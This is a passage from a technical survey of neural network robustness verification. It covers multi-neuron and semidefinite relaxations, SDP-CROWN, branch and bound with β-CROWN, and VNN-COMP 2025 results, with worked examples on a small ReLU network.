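PMNR decided 99 more queries than DeepPoly, but 65 of these came from a single network. It was slower on many easy queries because the extra constraints were unnecessary. The version with constraints for nearly all neurons was usually far too slow, but it decided every query on the bilinear network. It averaged 6,485 seconds there, compared with 54 for PMNR. Because this version was PMNR's code applied to more neurons and ran on two processor cores, its poor results are weak evidence about PRIMA.

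### Why larger groups do not remove the limit

Grouping a whole layer of neurons should give better bounds than grouping three at a time, but *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that even this does not always give the exact answer. The paper considers the best possible layerwise relaxation, which takes the convex set of values that the previous layers allow and computes the convex hull of all the resulting input–output pairs at each layer. kPoly and PRIMA are looser versions of this relaxation.

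The proof uses networks like the following, which has a single input x in [−1, 1]:

- u1 = ReLU(x + 1) and u2 = ReLU(x),
- f = 2|u1 − 1| + 2|u2 − 0.5| − 0.5.

Each absolute value needs two more ReLUs, since |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t). As x rises from −1 to 1, the pair (u1, u2) moves in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then in another to (2, 1). The smallest margin along this path is 0.5, so the network is robust. But any convex set that contains both ends of the path also contains their midpoint, (1, 0.5), where f = −0.5.

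Later layers cannot exclude this point, because their constraints must hold for every value that the earlier layers allow. Only a constraint that connects f directly with x could exclude it, and a layerwise relaxation has none. Scaling up the output weights can make the error arbitrarily large. The original small network avoids the problem because its possible pairs (a1, a2) fill a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), which is convex.

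One could also take convex hulls over several consecutive layers. A hull over the whole network gives exact bounds, but computing it is as hard as the original problem. Mao and colleagues show that covering any fixed share of the layers below 100% is not enough for exact bounds. In their proof, they split a network into two parts and insert layers between them that pass values on unchanged, until no block of layers covered by one hull reaches from one part to the other. If each hull covers 90% of the layers, extending a four-layer network to 50 layers is enough to do this. The result also holds for activations such as sigmoid and tanh.

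The theorems show that bad networks exist for every such relaxation, but they don't show that such networks are common. They also assume that the constraints hold for all inputs in the ball. A verifier can instead assume a violation, as INVPROP does, which is enough to verify the example above even with triangles. If f ≤ 0, then |x| ≤ 0.25 and u2 ≥ 0.25 + |x|. On this smaller interval, the triangle gives u2 ≤ 0.5x + 0.125, which contradicts the lower bound.

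### Rewriting the network or dividing the input

Mao and colleagues also state that every ReLU network has an equivalent one for which the best layerwise relaxation is exact. Their proof adds neurons that copy the input into every hidden layer, so that it is still available to the last layer. This construction fails on the example above, where u1 = x + 1 is already a copy of the input, apart from the constant. The convex hull still contains the point (1, 0.5), and carrying the copy through the later layers doesn't remove that point.

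The statement itself is true for a simpler reason. If m is the true minimum of f on the ball, the network m + ReLU(f − m) computes the same function there, and its lower bound is m. Another ReLU can make the upper bound exact in the same way. But this construction requires knowing the true minimum and maximum in advance. It also works with plain intervals, so it does not show an advantage of multi-neuron constraints.

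Their example of the maximum function is more informative. On the square [0, 1] × [0, 1], a network can compute max(x1, x2) as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). The triangle gives an upper bound of 1.5. Relaxing the ReLU jointly with the neuron carrying x2 gives ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2, and therefore the exact bound of 1. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues' inequalities include this one. kPoly's bound stays at 1.5 for any k, because kPoly groups unstable neurons and this network has only one. The pair constraint in the small network was an example of the opposite case, so neither approach is always tighter.

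Splitting the input set restores exact bounds without changing the network. The best layerwise relaxation is exact on any convex piece whose image stays convex after every layer. In the one-input example, splitting at x = 0 gives two pieces, and (u1, u2) traces a straight segment on each. The relaxation then finds the true minimum of 0.5.

The network is linear wherever the on/off pattern of its ReLUs is fixed, so such a division always exists, and one piece per pattern is enough. Some networks need fewer pieces, although Mao and colleagues say that single-neuron relaxations need at least one per pattern. For example, a single triangle gives the exact range of ReLU(x) on [−1, 1].

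The saving can still be exponential. A network that computes the maximum of d numbers by repeating the two-number construction has 2ᵈ⁻¹ patterns on the unit cube. According to Mao and colleagues, branch and bound with DeepPoly has to examine all of them, while the best layerwise relaxation is exact without branching.

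## Semidefinite relaxations and Euclidean perturbations

Multi-neuron constraints recover some of the dependence between neurons by treating them in small groups. A semidefinite relaxation covers the whole network at once by adding a variable for every product of two neuron values. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) introduced this method for ReLU networks of any depth. It is much tighter than the triangle relaxation on many networks, but it needs far more computation. It also works well for ℓ2 perturbations, where ordinary layer bounds perform badly.

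### From ReLUs to a matrix of products

Three conditions describe a ReLU exactly:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ h, a(a − h) = 0.

The last condition forces a to equal either 0 or h, and the first two make it the larger of the two. Only the last condition is nonlinear, because it contains the products a² and ah. To remove them, we collect the number 1, all inputs and all activations in a vector v and form the matrix P = vvᵀ, whose entries are the pairwise products of the entries of v. The ReLU conditions are linear in the entries of P, and so are the bounds l ≤ x ≤ u when written as x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu.

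A matrix P of the form vvᵀ has rank one, and this constraint is not convex. Raghunathan and colleagues drop it and require only that P be positive semidefinite, meaning zᵀPz ≥ 0 for every vector z. The relaxed problem is a semidefinite program (SDP), which is convex. Every actual input still gives an admissible P, so the SDP's minimum is a valid lower bound on the margin.

Any positive semidefinite matrix is a table of dot products between vectors, so the SDP in effect replaces each number with a vector. A vector e of length 1 stands for the constant 1, and a neuron's value is the projection of its vector onto e. Zhang (2020) points out in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* that the matrix has rank one exactly when all the vectors lie along e. The relaxation lets them point in other directions.

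For a single ReLU, the condition a(a − h) = 0 places the vector for a on a sphere that has the vector for h as a diameter. The highest projection onto e is therefore

a ≤ (h + ‖h‖)/2,

where ‖h‖ is the length of the vector and h its projection. If the vector lies along e, its length is |h| and the formula gives the exact ReLU. Otherwise the length exceeds |h| and the output can be too large. If h lies between l and u, then ‖h‖² ≤ (l + u)h − lu. With the bounds [−2, 2], this gives a ≤ 0.5h + 1, the same as the triangle. With [−1, 3], it allows an output of 0.87 at h = 0, where the triangle allows only 0.75. For one ReLU in isolation, the SDP is never tighter than the triangle.

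### What the products capture

The advantage appears with two neurons. In the small network, the vectors for x1 and x2 have length at most 1, and h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x1 − x2 are the diagonals of the parallelogram they span. Hence

‖h1‖² + ‖h2‖² = 2‖x1‖² + 2‖x2‖² ≤ 4.

Either length can reach 2, but not both together, and their sum is at most 2√2. Adding the bounds for the two ReLUs gives

a1 + a2 ≤ x1 + √2.

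The triangles give x1 + 2 and the pair constraint from the previous section gives x1 + 1, so the SDP bound lies between them. It proves h3 ≤ −0.086, so the third neuron is always off. A verifier that uses this bound on h3 as a layer bound can certify the margin 0.4 − a3, which LP-ALL could not.

The SDP's advantage over the linear program grows with the size of the layer. For m ReLUs with d inputs and random weights of +1 or −1, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the linear program's upper bound on the sum of the outputs is at least md/2, while the SDP's is, with high probability, at most a constant times (m√d + d√m). If m = d, the ratio of the linear program's bound to the SDP's grows like √d.

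They also tested three MNIST networks at ℓ∞ radius 0.1. On a four-layer network trained against PGD, the SDP certified 82% of the images and a linear program certified none, while 91% withstood the attack. Both methods used interval layer bounds, which particularly disadvantaged the linear program. Later papers report 27% and 65% for linear programs on the same network. On a network Wong and Kolter trained for the linear relaxation, the SDP certified 80% and the linear program 78%. The SDP took about 25 minutes per image, compared with five for the linear program.

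### Layer bounds in deep networks

The SDP can be written without layer bounds, but it then loses much of its strength after the first layer. For the margin 0.4 − a3 in the small network, one SDP over all three ReLUs allows a3 = 0.58 and returns −0.18, which is worse than LP-ALL's −0.1. The SDP forces the projection of h3's vector below −0.086, but the vector can still be long, so (h3 + ‖h3‖)/2 can be positive. Adding the interval bounds 0 ≤ a1 ≤ 2 and 0 ≤ a2 ≤ 2 helps only a little, since a3 can still reach at least 0.54. The verifier needs to bound h3 first and then use that bound.

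Raghunathan and colleagues saw the same on real networks, where more than 90% of the images remained uncertified without the constraints that layer bounds supply in the hidden layers. Zhang studied a modified problem in which the attacker looks for the nearest input whose output comes within a given distance of a target. He proved that the SDP for this problem is exact with one hidden layer under mild assumptions, and explained why it is usually loose with several.

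Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio directly test the layer bounds in *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations*. They build on LayerSDP, which replaces the large matrix with a smaller one for each pair of neighbouring layers and requires the matrices to agree where they overlap. This relaxation is as tight as the one with the full matrix, and LayerSDP also adds the triangle's upper edge. Lan and colleagues then multiply known inequalities to obtain new linear constraints, or cuts. For example, if x ≥ l and a ≥ k, then (a − k)(x − l) ≥ 0, which is linear in the entries of the matrix.

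The table shows how many of the first 100 MNIST images each version certified. Symbolic bounds, like back-substitution, track how neurons depend on shared inputs. The last two networks are the ones called 5 × 100 and 8 × 100 in the previous section.

| Network | LayerSDP, interval bounds | LayerSDP, symbolic bounds | With cuts, interval bounds | With cuts, symbolic bounds | PGD limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
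| PGD-trained, four layers | 80 | 91 | 88 | 94 | 94 |
| 5 × 100 | 60 | 75 | 82 | 90 | 91 |
| 8 × 100 | 22 | 35 | 56 | 70 | 86 |

Better layer bounds allowed 6 to 15 more images to be certified in every case, with the relaxation otherwise unchanged. This is evidence against the finding, mentioned earlier, that layer bounds do little for semidefinite relaxations. The certification rates are also high compared with those in the previous section, where PRIMA certified 51% and 43% of images on the last two networks. But the version with cuts took about 55 minutes per image on the 5 × 100 network and three hours on the 8 × 100 network.

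Because there are so many possible cuts, Lan and colleagues add only a fraction of them, starting with those for the largest weights. In tests on small random networks, the first 20% of cuts gave most of the improvement. *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) presents a method that repeatedly adds cuts to exclude the current false solution. The gap shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows, but each round requires solving the full SDP again.

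Lan and colleagues certified 82% of the images on a much larger, specially trained network with more than 7,000 hidden neurons. They report 0% for a linear program, which is doubtful. Plain interval propagation certified 80% on the same network, and a linear program built on interval bounds cannot be looser than those bounds.

### Why the matrix becomes too large

The matrix has a row and a column for every input and every neuron. Chiu and Zhang (2022) note in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* that it has about a million entries for an MNIST network with only 200 ReLUs. Standard interior-point solvers need memory proportional to the fourth power of the number of neurons, and running time proportional to the sixth. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic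 networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* that such a solver would need about 10 petabytes of memory for 10,000 neurons.

The SDP-FO solver avoids storing the matrix. It solves the dual problem, where any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound. For fixed multipliers, the penalised objective is a quadratic function of the neuron values, and the smallest eigenvalue of a related matrix limits how low this function can go. An iterative method can estimate that eigenvalue from matrix-vector products, each of which takes about as much work as a forward and a backward pass through the network. Memory use therefore grows only linearly. The final certificate uses an exact eigenvalue calculation, which takes about five minutes on a large convolutional network, compared with 0.2 seconds for an estimate.

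On an MNIST network with about 10,000 neurons, SDP-FO achieved 87.8% verified accuracy at ℓ∞ radius 0.1, compared with 0.4% for a linear program and an upper bound of 95.2% from PGD attacks. On a CIFAR-10 network with about 20,000 neurons, it achieved 32.8% at radius 2/255, compared with 2.2% for the linear program and a PGD upper bound of 64%. SDP-FO can therefore be used on networks with more than 10,000 neurons, but a single image could take three hours, and Dathathri and colleagues found that the bounds became looser as networks grew.

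Chiu and Zhang instead write the matrix as UUᵀ, where U has one short row for each neuron. Each row has at most ten numbers, so the number of variables grows linearly with the number of neurons. The factored problem is not convex, so an optimiser may stop at a local minimum, which is not a valid lower bound. They therefore use the optimiser's multipliers in the dual, which proves a lower bound. On one of the networks Salman and colleagues used to demonstrate the convex relaxation barrier, this method certified 76.2% of the images under ℓ2 perturbations, compared with 20.9% for linear programming and 67.2% for α,β-CROWN. The upper limit from PGD attacks was 77.4%.

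### Doubly non-negative relaxations

Constraining the signs of products of variables can tighten an SDP further. Splitting each pre-activation h into a positive part p and a negative part n, with h = p − n and pn = 0, makes all variables non-negative. Their products must then be non-negative too, which the ordinary SDP does not enforce.

*A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (2022) gives an exact convex formulation based on this splitting. It requires the matrix to have the form BBᵀ, where B has no negative entries. Checking whether a given matrix has this form is NP-hard, so the formulation doesn't make the problem easier. The doubly non-negative relaxation replaces this requirement with two necessary conditions, that the matrix is positive semidefinite and has no negative entries.

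Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)^2*, solve this relaxation with the same factorisation, using only two numbers per row. They plot the allowed outputs for a pair of neurons identical to a1 and a2 in the small network, and the region is strictly smaller than the SDP's. Certifying a solution is harder than before. The extra constraints usually leave many sets of multipliers, and the set the optimiser returns may fail to prove a bound even when the solution is optimal. Zhang and colleagues therefore maximise the smallest eigenvalue of the certificate matrix to search for a set that works.

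In tests on random networks with two inputs, the relaxation matched the exact answer in all but two instances. The factored solver reached the relaxation's optimum in 84 to 100% of cases, depending on the architecture. But these networks are tiny, and searching for a certificate means solving another SDP as large as the original. In a scaling test, a standard solver for the unfactored relaxation ran out of memory on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons. Nobody yet knows whether the relaxation is as tight on large trained networks.

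### Why boxes suit Euclidean balls badly

An ℓ2 ball of radius ρ allows a large change to one coordinate or small changes to many, but not large changes to many. The smallest box around the ball allows every coordinate to change by ρ at once, so its corners are √n·ρ from the centre, where n is the number of coordinates. For a 784-pixel image, that is 28 times the ball's radius.

Back-substitution computes exact bounds on the first layer, and its last step uses the dual norm to minimise over the true ball, so it does not simply verify a ball 28 times as large. It still loses precision because the lines bounding each activation function must hold over a whole box of pre-activations.

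Suppose that a layer's pre-activations fill a ball of radius ρ around zero, and let c be the coefficients of the ReLU outputs. Each upper line is 0.5h + ρ/2, and the total constant in the lower bound is −ρ‖min(g, 0)‖₁, where g contains the slopes after substitution. If the bound has to hold only on the ball, the ℓ2 norm can replace the ℓ1 norm:

−ρ‖min(g, 0)‖₂.

The ℓ1 norm of n numbers is at most √n times their ℓ2 norm, so the constant can shrink by up to this factor.

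### SDP-CROWN

Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, build this improvement into back-substitution. Their method takes the slopes g from α-CROWN and replaces only the constant. For every h within distance ρ of a centre ĥ and any λ > 0,

c · ReLU(h) ≥ g · h − ½[ λ(ρ² − ‖ĥ‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ ],

with φᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ − λĥᵢ, gᵢ + λĥᵢ, 0).

The formula comes from the dual of a small SDP for one layer. It adds one parameter, λ, per layer, whereas a full SDP for n neurons needs about n² variables. The verifier optimises λ and the slopes together by gradient steps. For a ball centred at zero, the best λ gives the largest constant valid for the chosen slopes.

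In the small network with an ℓ2 ball of radius 1, the pairs (h1, h2) fill a disc of radius √2. To bound a1 + a2 from above, we set c = (−1, −1) and g = (−0.5, −0.5), which gives ‖φ‖² = 0.5. The constant −½(2λ + 0.5/λ) reaches its maximum of −1 at λ = 0.5. Hence a1 + a2 ≤ x1 + 1, whereas the box gives x1 + 1.41, so the constant shrinks by the full factor of √2. The resulting bound h3 ≤ −0.5 is exact.

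Later layers also need an enclosing ball or ellipsoid. The simplest way to get one is to multiply the radius by the weight matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. SDP-CROWN can also use an ellipsoid with a different width for each neuron, but the ellipsoid's axes must be parallel to the coordinate axes.

In 2025, Chiu and colleagues ran their experiments on networks they had retrained to have a small Lipschitz constant, the largest possible change in output per unit change in input. On a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons and ℓ2 radius 8/255, SDP-CROWN verified 63.5% of 200 images at 73 seconds per image, while α-CROWN verified 2.5%. The PGD limit was 72.5%. Multiplying the spectral norms of all layers, which takes about a second, verified 47.5%. The same kind of shortcut did very badly in the ℓ∞ tests by Weng and colleagues, so its success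 here shows how much the retraining helps.

### Keeping the correlations in the weight matrix

A weight matrix generally turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid. Suppose the first layer of the small network were h1 = x1 + 0.1x2 and h2 = x1 − 0.1x2. Over the ℓ2 ball of radius 1, h1 and h2 differ by at most 0.2. SDP-CROWN's axis-parallel ellipsoid is a disc of radius √2, which allows a difference of 2. The disc is too wide in this direction by a factor of ten, which is the ratio of the matrix's largest stretch factor to its smallest.

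Affine-image SDP-CROWN, the newer method of Chiu and colleagues, keeps the tilted set {Wx + b}, where x lies in the previous layer's ellipsoid. For the first layer this set is exact. Deriving a linear bound over it in the same way leads to the condition

σI ⪰ M, with M = D Wᵀ diag(λ) W D.

The symbol ⪰ means that σI − M is positive semidefinite. D contains the widths of the input ellipsoid, and λ now has one multiplier per neuron. The constant in the bound contains −σ/2, so the smallest σ that satisfies the condition gives the tightest bound. Finding it exactly would again require solving a large dense SDP. The 2025 method in effect sets σ to the square of WD's spectral norm times the largest λ, which discards most of the matrix's structure.

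The new method uses diagonal dominance. No eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix exceeds the largest value, over all rows, of the diagonal entry plus the absolute values of the other entries. One can also rescale the rows and columns by positive numbers s, so it is enough that

σ ≥ Mᵢᵢ + Σ (sⱼ/sᵢ)|Mᵢⱼ| for every row i, with the sum over j ≠ i.

In the example with coefficients 1 and 0.1, take D = I and λ = (1, 0). The smallest valid σ is 1.01, but the spectral norm gives 2. The row sums give 1.1 without scaling and 1.01 with the best scaling.

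The verifier optimises s, λ and the slopes together, so the slopes no longer have to come from α-CROWN. This freedom reduces functional loss, while the tilted set reduces geometric loss. In convolutional layers, an entry of M can be nonzero only if its two inputs share a filter window, so a GPU can compute the row sums without storing a dense matrix.

### The 2026 experiments

Chiu and colleagues compared the methods on nine networks from the 2025 paper and five trained without Lipschitz regularisation. The table gives verified accuracy, in percent, for the five unregularised networks and then for three of the others. The branch-and-bound methods, including β-CROWN, had 150 seconds per problem.

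| Network | ℓ2 radius | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image, branch and bound | PGD limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-small, normal training | 0.15 | 3 | 29.5 | 42 | 69 | 86.5 | 98 |
| MNIST, CNN-small, adversarial training | 0.25 | 0 | 2.5 | 33 | 90.5 | 96.5 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-small, normal training | 8/255 | 5 | 24 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 61.5 | 75.5 |
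| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 9 | 39.5 | 49 | 63.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4 | 32/255 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 14.5 | 37.5 | 42 | 53 |
| MNIST, MLP, regularised | 1.0 | 1.5 | 39 | 32.5 | 44 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A, regularised | 24/255 | 7.5 | 20 | 49 | 51.5 | 54 | 55.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge, regularised | 8/255 | 2.5 | 6 | 63.5 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 72.5 |

The original SDP-CROWN's verified accuracy was already within seven percentage points of the PGD limit on the regularised CNN-A, but more than 54 points below it on CNN-A-Adv, where it verified fewer images than β-CROWN. The new method raised verified accuracy on CNN-A-Adv from 9% to 39.5% without splitting, and branch and bound added another 9.5 points. The product of the spectral norms verified no images on any of the five unregularised networks.

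The extra accuracy takes more time. On CNN-A-Adv, the average time was 2.5 seconds for α-CROWN, 8 for SDP-CROWN, 25 for the affine-image method and 49 for the affine-image method with branch and bound. β-CROWN took 122 seconds, largely because many problems reached the time limit.

An ablation on regularised and unregularised networks shows where the gain comes from. In the unregularised networks, optimising the slopes freely tightened the bounds, the tilted set tightened them further, and optimising the scaling s gave the best result. In the regularised networks, all variants gave almost the same bounds because the propagated ball was already nearly tight. The main comparison used the tilted set only in the first layer of the unregularised networks, so extending it to later layers might tighten the bounds further.

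One result on the regularised MLP needs checking. The 2025 paper reports that Chiu and Zhang's low-rank SDP verified 53% of the images at radius 1.0, with a PGD limit of 54%. The 2026 paper gives a PGD limit of 50.5% for the same network and radius. If both papers used the same images, the SDP certified at least 2.5% of them despite a successful attack, which a sound verifier cannot do.

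## Splitting neurons when the relaxation is too loose

A verifier that returns "unknown" can pick an unstable ReLU and treat h ≥ 0 and h < 0 as separate cases. In the first case a = h and in the second a = 0, so this neuron no longer needs a relaxation. The verifier bounds the margin in both cases, discards any case with a positive bound, and splits another neuron in the cases that remain. This procedure is called branch and bound, and its cases form a search tree. The search ends when every case has a positive bound or when the verifier finds an input with a negative margin. If it stops earlier, the lowest bound among the current cases is still valid for the whole ball.

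A verifier can split the input ranges instead. This works well for networks with few inputs, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Verifiers for image classifiers therefore usually split neurons.

### Three cases for the small network

For the margin 0.4 − a3, the best lower bound from the triangle relaxation was −0.1, although the true minimum is 0.4. Splitting neurons gives three cases, which are enough to certify that the margin is positive.

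- If h1 < 0, then a1 = 0 and h3 = a2 − 2.5. Since a2 is at most 2, h3 ≤ −0.5.
- If h1 ≥ 0 and h2 ≥ 0, then a1 + a2 = h1 + h2 = 2x1, so h3 ≤ −0.5.
- If h1 ≥ 0 and h2 < 0, then a2 = 0 and h3 = h1 − 2.5 ≤ −0.5.

The third neuron is off in every case, so the margin is 0.4. Splitting only h1 would not be enough. With h1 ≥ 0 and h2 still unstable, the upper line for a2 gives h3 ≤ 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 − 1.5. This upper bound reaches 0.5 at (1, 1), so the bound on the margin stays at −0.1.

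The number of cases depends on the layer bounds. Suppose the verifier doesn't recompute the range of h3 after a split. With the range [−2.5, 0.5] from back-substitution, the upper line gives a3 ≤ (h3 + 2.5)/6 ≤ 0.33, so the margin is at least 0.067 in all three cases. With the interval range [−2.5, 1.5], the line gives a3 ≤ 0.75, and the lower bound on the margin is −0.35. The verifier must then split h3 as well, which makes six cases if it splits h3 last, or four if it splits h3 first.

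### Contradictory splits

With n unstable ReLUs there are at most 2ⁿ cases, and the network is linear in each of them. Branch and bound always finishes if a linear programming solver bounds each case, because the solver keeps h ≥ 0 or h < 0 as a constraint. Back-substitution uses the split only to replace the neuron's two lines with an exact one, and then minimises over the whole ball, including inputs that belong to other cases. Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound with back-substitution alone can remain undecided even after every ReLU has been split.

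For example, the margin 0.5 + a1 + a2 needs no splitting, since a1 and a2 are never negative, but suppose the verifier splits both neurons anyway. In the case h1 ≥ 0 and h2 ≥ 0, the margin equals 0.5 + 2x1. Back-substitution gives a minimum of −1.5, at x1 = −1, and no unstable neuron is left to split. But x1 is half of h1 + h2, so it can't be negative in this case, and the true minimum is 0.5.

Some cases contain no inputs. For example, no input satisfies h1 < 0, h2 < 0 and h3 ≥ 0, because the first two conditions give h3 = −2.5. If the margin is 0.1 + a3, back-substitution still replaces a3 by h3 in this case and computes a margin of −2.4.

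Xu and colleagues restored completeness by using a linear programming solver to detect such empty cases. Because the solver is slow, their verifier calls it only when back-substitution stops making progress, for example when 12,000 cases remain open in their experiments. If the solver rules out a case, the verifier then tests the case it was split from, because ruling out that case removes all the cases below it in the tree.

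### β-CROWN

β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, builds the split constraints into back-substitution. When the backward pass reaches a neuron with the split h ≥ 0, it subtracts βh from the expression, for some β ≥ 0. For the split h < 0, it adds βh. Either change can only lower the expression's value within the case, so a lower bound on the new expression is also a lower bound on the margin there. INVPROP treats the condition f ≤ 0 in the same way.

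In the first example, the expression becomes 0.5 + h1 + h2 − β₁h1 − β₂h2. With both multipliers equal to 1, it is 0.5 everywhere, which is the true minimum. In the second example, it becomes 0.1 + (1 − β)h3 = 2.5β − 2.4. This is positive once β exceeds 0.96 and grows without limit, which proves the case is empty.

Any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound, and the verifier optimizes them and the lower slopes together by gradient ascent. Wang and colleagues proved that, for fixed layer bounds, the best slopes and multipliers give the same bound as the linear program with all split constraints. Branch and bound with β-CROWN is therefore complete without a separate solver. The multipliers can also tighten the layer bounds.

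The table compares verifiers on the Base, Wide and Deep networks from earlier sections, with 100 properties each and a one-hour limit. Each entry gives the average time, the average number of subproblems and the share of timeouts. The first three rows use the BaBSR rule for choosing splits, and the last uses a newer rule, FSB.

| Bounding method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | 2,368 s, 1,021, 36% | 2,871 s, 813, 49% | 2,751 s, 401, 39% |
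| α-CROWN with solver checks | 695 s, 119,523, 17% | 496 s, 80,520, 9% | 106 s, 2,455, 1% |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR | 226 s, 509,609, 6% | 118 s, 217,691, 3% | 6.1 s, 205, 0% |
| β-CROWN, FSB | 118 s, 208,018, 3% | 78 s, 116,913, 2% | 5.7 s, 41, 0% |

Adding the multipliers reduced the number of subproblems by 92% on Deep, where timeouts hardly affect the comparison. The number rose on Base and Wide, probably because the verifier processes many more subproblems before a timeout. On Base, β-CROWN with BaBSR took about 0.4 milliseconds per subproblem, compared with 2.3 seconds for linear programs. Much of this speed comes from bounding hundreds of subproblems at once on a GPU.

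β-CROWN is also a strong inexact verifier when stopped early. On the 5 × 100 MNIST network from earlier sections, it certified 69.9% of 1,000 images, while PRIMA, which uses multi-neuron constraints, certified 51%. On a small convolutional MNIST network, it certified 72.7%, and attacks showed that at most 73.2% could be certified. On an adversarially trained MNIST network at ℓ∞ radius 0.3, it certified 70.5% in 21 seconds per image. SDP-FO, the semidefinite verifier from the previous section, certified 43.4% and took more than 20 hours.

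Splitting doesn't always beat a tighter relaxation. The semidefinite method of Lan and colleagues certified 90 of the first 100 images on the 5 × 100 network, but it took about 55 minutes per image, compared with 102 seconds for β-CROWN.

### Choosing the neuron to split

BaBSR ranks neurons by a score based on triangle height and coefficient, much like the Clip-and-Verify score described earlier. FSB takes the best few candidates from BaBSR, computes quick bounds for both cases of each, and picks the one with the largest improvement. On Deep, FSB cut the number of subproblems from 205 to 41, but the time only from 6.1 to 5.7 seconds.

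Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, instead use the input point where the proof failed to choose which neuron to split. Back-substitution ends with a linear lower bound on the margin, and the signs of its coefficients determine the corner of the input box where this bound is lowest. If the real network has a negative margin at that corner, the verifier has found an adversarial example. Otherwise, it splits a neuron whose relaxation error at that corner contributes to the false violation.

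In the small network with margin 0.4 − a3, the lower bound is 0.067 − x1/6, which is lowest at x1 = 1. The coefficient of x2 is zero, so their rule sets x2 to its lower limit, −1. At (1, −1), h1 is 0 and h2 is 2. The upper line for a1 is too high by 1 there, while the one for a2 is exact, so of these two neurons, the first is the one to split.

Li and colleagues motivate the method with two neurons that have equal output weights. Neuron A has the range [−2, 18] and neuron B has the range [−4, 4]. At the point of failure, A's pre-activation is 8 and B's is 0, so their upper lines are too high by 1 and 2, respectively. Choosing the wider range would select A, although B causes the larger error. This is a good argument against using width alone, but a rule based on triangle height would also choose B, because the heights are 1.8 for A and 2 for B. The new rule differs from the height rule if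 B's range is [−3, 3]. B's triangle is then only 1.5 high, so the height rule would choose A, but B's error at the point of failure is 1.5, which is still larger than A's.

They report smaller search trees and shorter running times on MNIST and CIFAR-10 than with established branching rules.

### Tighter bounds inside the tree

Tighter bounds let the verifier close cases earlier. In tests by De Palma and colleagues, they cut the number of subproblems by up to 71%. On the small fully connected MNIST networks, Wang and colleagues spent 80% of the time budget computing some of the layer bounds with mixed-integer programs and the rest on splitting. They found that the tighter bounds helped, so part of β-CROWN's lead over PRIMA on the 5 × 100 network comes from its layer bounds.

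The competition benchmark Relusplitter tests the opposite change, using networks rewritten to have more unstable neurons while computing the same function. In 2025, the verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines α-CROWN and β-CROWN with branch and bound, solved 78% of the benchmark's problems, and the verifier PyRAT solved 35%.

Cutting planes also tighten the bounds. They are extra linear constraints that exclude false solutions without excluding any input that still needs checking. GCP-CROWN extends bound propagation to handle general cutting planes, and BICCOS derives them from cases that branch and bound has already verified.

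The small network shows how much one closed case can be worth. Let z1 and z2 be 1 if the first and second neurons are on and 0 if they are off. Once the verifier has certified the case where both are on, every remaining input satisfies

z1 + z2 ≤ 1.

The mixed-integer description of a ReLU includes a ≤ uz, so a1 ≤ 2z1 and a2 ≤ 2z2. Together these give a1 + a2 ≤ 2 and h3 ≤ −0.5, even when z1 and z2 are fractional. The verifier can therefore skip the other two cases. NeuralSAT, a verifier built on SAT-solving techniques, also learns from conflicts between splits.

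Clip-and-Verify uses the constraints from splits to shrink the input box and tighten layer bounds. Its developers added it to α,β-CROWN in 2025 and reported that it could reduce problem size and running time by more than half when verifying the stability of neural controllers. On the control benchmark lsnc, it saved less time.

### The 2025 competition

VNN-COMP is the main public comparison of these verifiers. Each problem has a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run all tools on cloud machines of equal price, and teams choose their tools' settings before seeing the final test problems. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. The best tool on each benchmark scores 100 and the others score proportionally, so a benchmark with 12 problems counts as much as one with 1,080.

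Seven tools competed on 16 regular benchmarks at VNN-COMP 2025. Out of a possible 1,600, α,β-CROWN scored 1,567, NeuralSAT 1,430, PyRAT 1,228, CORA 987, NNV 796, nnenum 740 and SobolBox 593. The organisers also calculated scores with a small numerical tolerance for counterexamples, which gave α,β-CROWN the full 1,600 points and reversed the order of NNV and nnenum. They conclude in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best tools are converging on GPU-based linear bound propagation combined with branch and bound.

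α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 regular problems. Of the 124 it left open, 71 were on CIFAR-100 networks, 27 on fully connected image classifiers from the CORA team, 25 on TinyImageNet networks and one on a network for recognising indoor objects. The table gives the share solved on several benchmarks, including some from the competition's extended track.

| Benchmark | Network | Parameters | Inputs | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT |
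|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | fully connected, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 100% | 99.5% |
| safeNLP | fully connected, text | 4,000 | 30 | 100% | 90.6% |
| CORA | fully connected, images | 0.6–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 85% | 82.2% |
| TinyImageNet | residual | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 87.5% | 51.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | residual | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 64.5% | 43% |
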